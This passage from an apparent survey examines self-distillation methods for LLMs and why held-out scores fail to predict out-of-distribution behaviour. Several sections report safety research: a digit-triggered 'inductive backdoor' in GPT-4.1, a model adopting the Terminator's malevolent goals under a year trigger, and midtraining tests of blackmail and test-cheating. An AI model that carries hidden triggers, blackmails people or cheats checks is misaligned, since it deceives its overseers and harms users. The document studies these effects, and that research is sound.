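Other results show that a model can use fewer uncertainty words without reasoning worse. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) first trains a model to revise its own answers, which makes phrases such as "let me start over" more common. A later self-distillation stage makes these phrases rarer again and halves the length of the answers, while accuracy continues to rise. When Kaur and colleagues tried a similar two-stage method, the second stage helped an instruction-tuned model but harmed a thinking model. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), incorrect answers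 contained more uncertainty words than correct ones, probably because a model that is stuck keeps reconsidering. Frequent uncertainty words can therefore be a sign of either careful checking or failure.

Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty didn't solve the problem either. When Kim, Luo and colleagues told it to include as much as possible, it went from 8.8 to 31.4 uncertainty words per answer. Training with this teacher still lowered AIME24 scores substantially, though slightly less than before.

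Kaur and colleagues isolated the solution's effect more directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, to match the token predictions of the larger Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy on AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT25, another 30-problem contest, rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the larger teacher also saw a reference solution, accuracy fell to 35.0%. It was 30.8% under on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which a copy of the student sees the reference solution and acts as the teacher. The student, the problems and the limit on answer length were the same, so showing the larger teacher the solution turned a gain into a loss.

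OPSD lowered the average score of all five thinking models tested, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. The largest drop was 17% of the starting score. On AIME24, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell by 13% under OPSD, compared with 45.9% under SDPO. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the training recipe.

The effect also depends on how long the model may reason at test time. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the models trained with OPSD did about as well as their starting models or better. With 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, they did about as well or worse, because their answers stayed short while the starting models used the extra tokens. Showing the teacher only the final answer caused less damage than showing it the full solution, which is consistent with the explanation based on richness.

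### Few problems and many

SDPO had improved accuracy in chemistry while making answers shorter and more confident. Kim, Luo and colleagues attribute the difference from mathematics to task coverage, the range of problems a model has to handle. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and its test questions come from the same set. A model that has learned a procedure for each type gains little from reconsidering its answers. In mathematics, a new problem may require an approach that isn't in the training data.

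They tested this by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 problems from DAPO-Math-17k. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores, and its answers became up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. On AIME24 and MATH500, GRPO improved more with more training problems. SDPO did worst with the fewest problems, and it scored below the starting model even after training on the full collection.

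With both methods, training on more problems led to better scores on new tests, although the paper describes the two as showing opposite patterns. The methods differ in whether training helped at all. SDPO's high training scores on small sets were on problems the model had already seen, and they coincided with the largest losses on other tests. The coding experiment showed a similar contrast.

The explanation for chemistry has less support. The experiment varied the number of mathematics problems but didn't separately vary how many types they covered. Competition problems may also require more searching than multiple-choice questions, regardless of the training set. An experiment that kept the number of problems fixed and varied the number of types would separate the effect of coverage from that of quantity.

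### The wrong solution, or none

OPSD first became known for improving mathematics scores, which is odd if giving the teacher the solution harms the student. Zhao and colleagues, who introduced OPSD, used Qwen3 models and turned thinking on for the teacher but off for the student. Their teacher therefore had both the solution and the thinking mode as advantages over the student.

Adhinarta and colleagues separated the two by giving the teacher the correct solution, the solution to a different problem, or no solution. The table shows average accuracy (%) on AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT25 for students tested with thinking off. The teacher had thinking on in all these runs.

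| Student | Before training | Right solution | Another problem's solution | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.1 | 19.5 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.0 | 45.8 | 46.1 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.3 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.8 | 50.8 | 52.1 | 55.7 |

A solution to another problem worked at least as well as the right one at every model size. Removing the solution helped the two larger models but lowered the scores of the two smaller ones by 7 and 11 points. Some solution text in the prompt seems to help small models, even if it belongs to another problem.

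The teacher's thinking mode mattered far more. When the researchers turned it off, Qwen3-8B scored between 19.1% and 20.4% with all three kinds of prompt, almost the same as its score before training. Students with a thinking teacher learned to reason at length in the mode meant for direct answers. They wrote the marker that closes a thinking block in up to 70% of their answers, although the prompt had already closed the block.

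Zhao and colleagues reported their gains with thinking on at test time. In that setting, Qwen3-8B rose from 63.1% to 65.0% when the teacher had the right solution, 65.1% when it had the wrong one, and 65.3% when it had none. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also varied the teacher's mode and its solution separately, and concludes that better scores alone can't show what the solution contributed.

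These results support one part of the explanation by Kim, Luo and colleagues, that the student picks up the teacher's way of reasoning. Scores usually fell in their SDPO runs, where the teacher's reasoning was shorter than the student's, and rose in OPSD with a thinking teacher, whose reasoning was longer than the student's.

The studies used different students, which may explain why their results seem to differ on whether the solution changes the teacher much. Adhinarta and colleagues had theirs write direct answers. Kaur and colleagues measured how often the teacher gave no next token a probability of 25% or more, which they took to mean that the answer could plausibly continue in several ways. For an instruction-tuned model, this happened at about 6% of positions with or without the solution. For a thinking model, the full solution reduced it from about 8.3% to 3.5%. A solution may therefore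 make little difference when the answer is direct, but a large difference when it is long and could change direction at many points.

Training results are consistent with this. OPSD lowered Qwen3-4B's average from 59.1% to 53.2% when the student trained with thinking on, but barely changed it, to 59.0%, with thinking off. The finding that a wrong solution works as well as the right one may not hold for students that think during training. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites an analysis of such students in which OPSD shortened correct answers more reliably than it corrected wrong ones.

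### Critiques that follow the student's steps

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of OPSD, argues that extra information helps only if the student can work it out alone at test time. It counts the reference solution among the least transferable kinds. A critique of the student's own attempt may transfer better, because it leaves the correct parts in place.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared the two kinds of hint. Qwen3-1.7B wrote solutions in numbered steps, and a larger model, QwQ-32B, critiqued them using the reference solution. The critic copied the correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step and continued the solution from there. The teacher then received this critique instead of the reference solution.

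On 30 held-out problems, with 12 attempts at each, average accuracy was 35.83% after training with critiques, 30.56% with reference solutions and 19.72% with GRPO.

The researchers explain the second gap by looking at individual tokens. For each token in the student's answer, self-distillation has an advantage of

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is +0.47 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.61. In the examples Kara and Ersoy plotted, giving the teacher a reference solution made the advantage negative at almost every token, even when the student's answer was fully correct, because the teacher assigned higher probabilities to the reference's wording and method. When the teacher was given a critique instead, the advantage was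 positive on correct steps and sharply negative at the mistake.

The form of the critique affected which errors the teacher made. When the critic copied the wrong step before correcting it, the teacher tended to repeat the mistake. When the critic only confirmed that the steps were correct, without copying them, the teacher drifted towards other wording and penalised correct work.

This result is hard to explain by richness alone. A critique that contains a complete corrected solution should reduce uncertainty about the answer roughly as much as a reference solution does, yet the critique was the better training signal. How closely the hint follows the student's own reasoning also seems to matter. The experiment provides less evidence about uncertainty words, because the student had thinking turned off and a limit of 2,048 tokens in training. Kaur and colleagues also found that solutions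 could help under short limits.

The test problems came from the same source as the 282 training problems, so the gains are in-distribution. Their size is uncertain because the 5.27-point gap amounts to fewer than two of the 30 test problems, and Kara and Ersoy used those problems to pick the best checkpoint for each method. Both self-distillation runs had a thinking teacher, which GRPO lacked, so part of the 16.11 points may come from the transfer of thinking that Adhinarta and colleagues observed.

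### Lost ability or an unfamiliar style

A model's accuracy can fall because it has lost an ability or because it has stopped using that ability well, and the score alone doesn't show which. Experiments in which researchers fine-tuned student models on a teacher model's answers to general chat prompts suggest that the second can happen. The researchers tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The students mostly kept their scores on instruction following and multiple-choice knowledge, but some did much worse on MATH-500 and olympiad problems, which require long reasoning. Weak teachers only partly explain the drop, because answers from stronger models also lowered the scores of Qwen students.

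Briefly retraining the damaged students on a small number of chat answers they had written before the first round of training usually recovered most of the loss. These answers were unrelated to the mathematics tests, so they could hardly have retaught the missing skills. Students also became more accurate when their solutions began with some text from their original versions. They had apparently kept much of their ability but were reasoning in a style that didn't suit them. Recovery was less complete for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after training that updated all its parameters, and reinforcement learning did not restore performance consistently.

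The solution-guided answers may have done similar damage, even though the model wrote them itself. An unfamiliar style alone doesn't seem to cause such damage. Models trained on chat answers they had written in the style of a pirate lost little except on instruction following. Solution-guided answers change the style and also omit the search for a solution. The model that fell to 20.21% on AIME24 may have forgotten how to search, or it may only have stopped searching. Retraining it on a few of its own unguided answers would test which explanation is right.

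## Why a held-out score does not settle performance elsewhere

Qwen3-8B reached similar training scores under SDPO and GRPO, but its accuracy on AIME24 kept falling only under SDPO. This can happen because a score on one source of examples only weakly limits what performance on another can be. The limit is weaker when the first source rarely contains the kinds of prompt that matter in the second.

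### What a random sample can establish

If a developer draws test prompts at random from the training source, the share of wrong answers estimates the model's average error on that source. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't extend it to other sources. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes a small test error as a guarantee only for new samples from exactly the same distribution.

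The average error on one source can still limit the average error on another if both contain the same types of prompt in different proportions. Let p(x) be the share of prompts of type x in the source, q(x) their share in the target, and e(x) the model's error rate on that type. Then

source error = Σ p(x) × e(x)

target error = Σ q(x) × e(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)] × p(x) × e(x)

If the ratio q(x)/p(x) is never larger than M, the target error is at most M times the source error.

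Suppose a model answers 5% of held-out prompts wrongly, and 2% of those prompts are about tax. The model could be wrong on 40% of the tax questions and 4.3% of everything else, because the tax errors would add only 0.8 points to the average. If tax questions make up 10% of the prompts in deployment, the largest ratio of deployment share to held-out share is 0.10/0.02 = 5, so the overall error rate there is at most 5 × 5% = 25%. For this model it would be 7.9%. If an accounting firm uses the model only for tax questions, the ratio is 50 and the bound is 250%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. This model's error rate would be 40%, but a model that gets every tax question wrong could have the same 5% held-out average.

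If the source contains no tax questions, p(x) is zero and the ratio has no upper limit. The held-out score then does not bound the error on tax questions.

Miller and colleagues describe another common kind of bound, which limits the difference between the two accuracies to the distance between the two distributions. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between any group's share of prompts in one source and its share in the other. When tax questions go from 2% to 10% of prompts, the distance is 8 points, so the error is at most 13%. This bound also works when a type is new but rare. If 3% of deployment prompts belong to a type absent from the source and the rest keep their old proportions, the overall error can rise by at most 3 points. For the accounting firm, however, the distance is 98 points, so this bound is useless too.

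A developer could report the error on tax questions separately, but would first have to think of tax as a category. A test of 1,000 prompts would also contain only about 20 tax questions, so the standard error would be 11 points. Both bounds also assume that the model's error on each type of prompt is the same in the held-out test as elsewhere. That may not hold, because users rarely repeat a prompt word for word, so the types have to be broad enough to include different questions. An accountant's tax questions, for example, may be harder than a student's.

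For a reward model, x must include both the prompt and the answer, which makes the ratios enormous. In the earlier example of over-optimisation, the ratio for a typical answer was nearly 500 million, so the bound is useless there even though the prompts did not change.

### Models with equal scores that differ elsewhere

These bounds describe what could go wrong, and in practice models with the same held-out scores often do behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A task is underspecified if many different models fit the training data and do equally well on held-out data, so that neither the training data nor the held-out score determines how the resulting model behaves elsewhere.

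McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) give a clear early example in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All runs used the same pretrained model and training examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

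On new MNLI pairs, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues also tested the runs on HANS, a dataset of pairs that a model can't solve with shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. A model that relies on it will label "the doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped, the runs' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%.

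The held-out test couldn't reveal this difference because it came from the same source as the training data, where the shortcut usually works. Later work suggests that the runs had reached different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the runs that did well on HANS and those that used the shortcut in separate basins of the training loss, which are regions of low loss separated by parameter settings where the loss is higher. Small random differences early in training can therefore decide which solution a model reaches, and further training on the same data may not change it.

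Similar variation has appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a far more capable model than BERT. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to act like a US president whenever the prompt contained a certain string of digits. A number at a fixed position in the string identified the president, so "57201609" stood for the 16th, Abraham Lincoln. The model learned this rule with only some random seeds, and in those runs its accuracy on presidents left out of training rose quickly from chance to perfect. The training loss showed no corresponding jump, so a developer watching only that loss would have missed the change.

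### When the two scores move together

The best evidence that a held-out score can predict performance elsewhere comes from image recognition, where in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores are often strongly correlated. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on held-out images from its training source and on images from a different source. The table gives R², the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that a straight-line fit to in-distribution accuracy explains after both are rescaled.

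| Training images | Out-of-distribution test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | A new test set collected in the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photos from another collection | 0.991 |
| ImageNet, larger photos | A new test set collected in the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images from later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photos with random noise added | 0.44 |

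The linear relationship held when the researchers changed model size, training length or the number of training images. Models that scored higher than others on their own source nearly always scored higher on the other source too, although each model usually scored lower there than on its own source.

The rescaling, called the probit, converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Miller and colleagues explain the straight lines with a simplified model in which two classes of examples form two round clouds of points. A shift to a new source moves the clouds' centres and changes their width. If α is the factor by which the shift rescales the original separation and γ the factor by which it widens the clouds, then

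probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy on the original source would have about 82% on the new one, and a classifier with 95% would have about 88%. Accuracy is lower on the new source in both cases, but it is predictable from accuracy on the original.

The approximation holds only if the shift does not target the classifier's weaknesses. If an adversary who knows the classifier chooses the shift, the line can disappear. Reward over-optimisation resembles this case, because training moves the policy towards the answers that the reward model overrates.

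Held-out accuracy also fails to predict accuracy under some ordinary shifts in the data. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs for each model didn't remove the variation. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 photos, accuracy on the original photos predicted accuracy on the noisy ones better if the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the photos, with R² rising from 0.44 to 0.93.

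*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that models with higher in-distribution accuracy can even have lower out-of-distribution accuracy if the training labels contain errors and the data has many irrelevant features. A model can fit a wrong label only by using features unrelated to the correct answer, and these features may cause errors on new data. Human preference labels contain many errors, so the same could happen in feedback training, but the paper's proof covers only linear classifiers.

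Miller and colleagues found the straight lines by comparing many models trained on one source, whereas a developer using feedback training compares one model before and after an update. Pretraining on other data can also change the line, as it did on photos from wildlife cameras, where pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues also cite work in which pretrained models began above the usual line and lost some of this advantage as fine-tuning raised their accuracy. Language models start feedback training after very broad pretraining, so they may have such an advantage to lose. On a rising line, both scores would move in the same direction, but PPO moved a Llama model's win rates on Reddit posts and news articles in opposite directions.

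### Training that changes which policy appears

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's performance can differ between two nearly identical sources. The researchers built a language model that behaves like a mixture of two characters, Alice and Bob. Every prompt was a multiple-choice science question preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers questions with label A and refuses those with label B, and Bob does the opposite. Each answer begins with the character's name, so the researchers could see which one the model was using.

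The researchers created the mixture by training Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, with SFT on 1,500 example answers, half from each character. The model then answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, regardless of the label. Next, they applied reinforcement learning on 480 questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on new questions with label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma model's 65%. On the same questions with label B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

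An idealised version shows why a gain under one label becomes a loss under the other. Suppose each character answers 60% of questions correctly under its own label and none under the other, and the model chooses Alice with probability w. Then

accuracy on A = 0.6 × w

accuracy on B = 0.6 × (1 − w)

The two accuracies always add up to 60%. Reinforcement learning on label A can raise the reward just by increasing w, which lowers accuracy on B by as much as it raises accuracy on A. In this version, accuracy on A rises from 30% to 60%, as it did in preliminary tests with ordinary sampling. The main experiment shows a smaller increase because the researchers tested the model by always taking its most probable next token, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters.

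Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse what happens when several policies are in the mixture. If w_i is the weight of policy i, r_i its expected reward on the training prompts and r̄ the average reward of the mixture, training pushes the policy's score up or down at the rate

w_i × (r_i − r̄)

Policies with less than the best reward eventually disappear. If two policies tie for the best reward, the one with the larger starting weight grows faster, because each policy's weight w_i multiplies the same advantage. Their behaviour on other prompts does not affect this, so a policy that would be much better on those prompts can grow more slowly than one the model already used more.

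The result held for Qwen, Llama and a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma. It also held when the researchers replaced the two artificial labels with two different tasks, science questions and reading comprehension. Accuracy on the task left out of reinforcement learning still fell to zero in every run.

One experiment used six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered questions under three labels and refused the rest. Training on A, D and F raised accuracy on those labels to about 60% and reduced it to zero on B, C and E. In a further experiment, the labels were years, and each policy answered questions only up to 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on 2025 questions made the model answer those but left it weak on 2026, and then training on 2026 questions improved performance only for that year. Accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout, but this is less informative than it looks because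 the mixture contained no policy that answered 2027 questions for training to select.

In all these experiments, the researchers first taught the model to behave differently under different labels. The results show that reinforcement learning can improve performance on one source and ruin it on another, even when the questions are identical, but they do not measure how often this happens in ordinary training. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their models as deliberately simple and artificial. Still, a held-out test with label A would have shown a substantial gain in every run, and the frequency-ratio bound would not have revealed the loss under label B, because that label never appeared in the test.

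### An effect that faded with distance

Conditional policies make the model's behaviour change abruptly at a label, but a training effect can also weaken gradually as the test becomes less like the training data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an example. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and later training. The researchers used it to test whether training on fictional articles, stories and lecture transcripts about AI systems facing a choice shapes a model's own behaviour. The AI behaves well in one set of documents, for instance by reporting a security flaw, and badly in the other.

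Researchers took a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and midtrained one copy on 230,000 documents of good behaviour and another on 230,000 documents of bad behaviour. A third copy had no midtraining. All three then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. None received safety training, which could have hidden the effect.

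The tests most similar to the training documents were multiple-choice questions about fictional AI systems, including some questions that were the starting point for those documents. The model trained on good behaviour scored highest on these tests, and the one trained on bad behaviour scored lowest. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less similar to the documents.

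In more realistic conversations, the differences mostly disappeared. The two midtrained models scored about the same on five of seven tests. On the other two, the model trained on documents about good behaviour was less likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario, but the one trained on documents about bad behaviour did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model without midtraining on every test. OpenAI suggests that reading about the subject may have made it more prominent to the model, whether the AI in the documents behaved well or badly. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests where the model had to carry out tasks, such as coding problems that it could pass only by cheating.

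The researchers trained the model on documents rather than with feedback, but their study is useful here because they measured the same change on tests that differed from the training data to varying degrees. A developer who had used only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the training worked.

Factors other than distance could also explain why the effect fades. The tests changed in format, from choosing an option to writing a reply and then to completing a task. Reinforcement learning came after midtraining and influenced the conversation and task scores more than the documents did, so the documents' effect may have worn off as well as failed to spread. OpenAI trained only one model of each kind, so the variation between runs is unknown.

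### Narrow training that spread widely

Betley and colleagues found the opposite pattern, which they call "weird generalization". They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for the name of a bird species and the model gives a common 19th-century name that is now obsolete. The model then responded on subjects unrelated to birds as if it were living in the 19th century. It described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38.

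The researchers offer an explanation based on probability. At least two kinds of behaviour fit the training examples perfectly: using 19th-century ideas about everything, or using them only about birds. For two such hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives

odds after training = odds before training × (probability of the examples under the broad behaviour / probability under the narrow one)

Every example is about birds, so both behaviours give the examples the same probability and the fraction is 1. If the broad behaviour was ten times as likely as the narrow one before training, it remains ten times as likely after 208 examples or 208,000. Betley and colleagues suggest that the broad behaviour was more likely in GPT-4.1 before this training because its pretraining text included many 19th-century writers but none who were old-fashioned only about birds. Examples of modern answers to other questions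 would make the narrow behaviour relatively more likely, because such answers are improbable under the broad behaviour.

This is another case of underspecification, but here the new data can't distinguish between several solutions, and the model's earlier training determines which one it learns. A held-out test with more questions about birds couldn't distinguish between them either.

Training can also produce the opposite of the intended behavior on prompts unlike the training examples. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals that the Terminator has in the second film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the character's malevolent goals from that film, although no training example had contained that year or those goals. In another experiment, training the model to name only Israeli dishes led it to give partisan pro-Israel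 answers to political questions.

Together with the midtraining results, these experiments show that the amount of training data does not reliably predict how broadly it affects a model's behaviour. Millions of words about AI behaviour had little effect on realistic tasks, while 208 short answers changed how the model described the world. The comparison isn't controlled, because the bird examples trained the model's own answers, and Betley and colleagues tested it without the long reinforcement learning that followed OpenAI's midtraining. Putting the bird model through similar reinforcement learning would show whether its odd behaviour also fades.

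Betley and colleagues say that they have no general theory for predicting which narrow datasets will change a model's behavior on other subjects, or in what direction, and that finding one may be difficult. They explained the bird result after running the experiment. A developer who wants to know how training on a new dataset will affect a model's behavior on other subjects still has to test the model on them.

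### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Testing every other subject is expensive, so it would help to have a warning sign that a developer could measure on the training task alone. Shenfeld and colleagues propose the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one on the new task's prompts. They use the divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty:

average over the starting model's answers of log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

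where π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one. This quantity becomes large when training makes answers rare that the starting model used to give. It requires no examples of the older tasks, which is its main attraction.

In the toy problem with images, KL divergence in the usual direction accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting, almost as much as this measure's 96%, and total variation accounted for 80%. Measures of how far the network's weights moved accounted for only 34% to 58%, and changes in its activations accounted for about half. Forgetting seems to depend on how much the model's answers change, since large changes in the weights sometimes caused no forgetting and small ones sometimes did.

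The measure also fits their comparison of four training methods on chemistry questions. Two methods trained the model on its own answers and two on stored answers. One method in each pair also used wrong answers as examples of what to avoid. Models trained on their own answers moved less and forgot less, while learning from wrong answers made little difference.

*GFT* (2026), which proposes a mixture of SFT and reward-based training, uses the average KL divergence on the training data as a proxy for forgetting. It also reports scores on other benchmarks, and the methods rank in the same order on both measures. SFT has the highest divergence and loses the most on those benchmarks.

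The evidence is weaker for language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit in their language model experiments (71%) to measurement noise. *Retaining by Doing* reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. If this is a linear correlation, KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. More divergence also didn't always go with more forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderate on one dataset and often negative on another, though with only six data points.

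The same study tested a KL penalty as a remedy, to limit the divergence during training, and the results were equally mixed. Two Qwen2.5 models lost mathematical ability after fine-tuning on synthetic news articles. The penalty almost prevented the loss in the 3-billion-parameter model, whose score fell from 37.2 to 23.9 without it and to 36.2 with it. It barely reduced the loss in the 7-billion-parameter model, whose score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without it and to 27.6 with it.

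The Alice and Bob experiment helps explain why no measure of this kind can be fully reliable. Suppose that, on prompts with label A, training changes the probability of Alice from 50% to 99% and the characters' answers stay the same. The KL divergence in the direction used by Shenfeld and colleagues is then

0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.6

In the original mixture, accuracy on label B falls almost to zero after this change. If both characters had answered questions under label B equally well, accuracy on B wouldn't change, but the KL divergence on label A would still be 1.6. That divergence depends only on the model's answers to the training task's prompts, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

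KL divergence on the training task is most useful for comparing runs that start from the same model and learn the same task. An unusually large value is a good reason to look for losses in older abilities, though a small value is weaker evidence that there were none. Shenfeld and colleagues note that they can't explain how a larger divergence disrupts older abilities and haven't tested the relationship in the largest models.

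### Many tests under one name

An in-distribution test uses data from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution test can use any other source, so one training run can have many different out-of-distribution results. The context distillation study, for example, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic news articles or on biomedical documents, then measured seven abilities that neither set of texts was meant to teach.

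| Test | Before | After news articles | After biomedical documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 47.4 | 53.9 | 53.5 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 25.3 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| Questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 34.7 | 26.9 | 37.5 |
| Reasoning about stories (MuSR) | 40.5 | 34.0 | 37.0 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 85.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 79.7 | 71.9 | 80.8 |
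| Programming (HumanEval) | 84.2 | 74.4 | 85.4 |

After training on the news articles, the average over all seven tests fell by 4.9 points. The average over only the first two tests rose by 3.8 points, while the average over the last three fell by 9.2. After training on the biomedical documents, the seven-test average rose by 1.5 points. Each of these figures depends on which tests are included and how much weight each one gets, so none of them is the model's out-of-distribution change.

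The study suggests that recent gains may be easier to disturb, which could explain the uneven losses. Instruction following, mathematics and programming had improved most between pretraining and the finished model. On the varied reasoning problems, by contrast, the finished Qwen3-8B had scored lower than its pretrained version, which reached 56.5, so fine-tuning may have restored some ability that post-training had suppressed.

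Even the ranking of two training methods can depend on the test. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning because SFT reinforces only the strategies in its examples, while reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions outside the training distribution, a Qwen3 model trained with SFT beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. The same SFT examples caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model, probably because another Qwen3 model had written them and they suited Gemma less well.

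There is also no agreed scale for how far a test is from the training data. A prompt can resemble the training data in subject or format without resembling it in both. After SDPO training on physics questions, Qwen3-8B improved on biology and chemistry but lost most of its accuracy in tool use. A single measure of distance from physics would not have made that pattern obvious in advance.

For an out-of-distribution result to be useful, researchers therefore need to identify the other source, state whether the prompts, the answers or the judge changed, and give the scores on that source before and after training. When developers know where people will use a model, they can also test it on a random sample of prompts from that setting. The score then estimates average performance there, with the same statistical guarantee as any held-out test. The guarantee holds only while people keep using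 the model in the same way.
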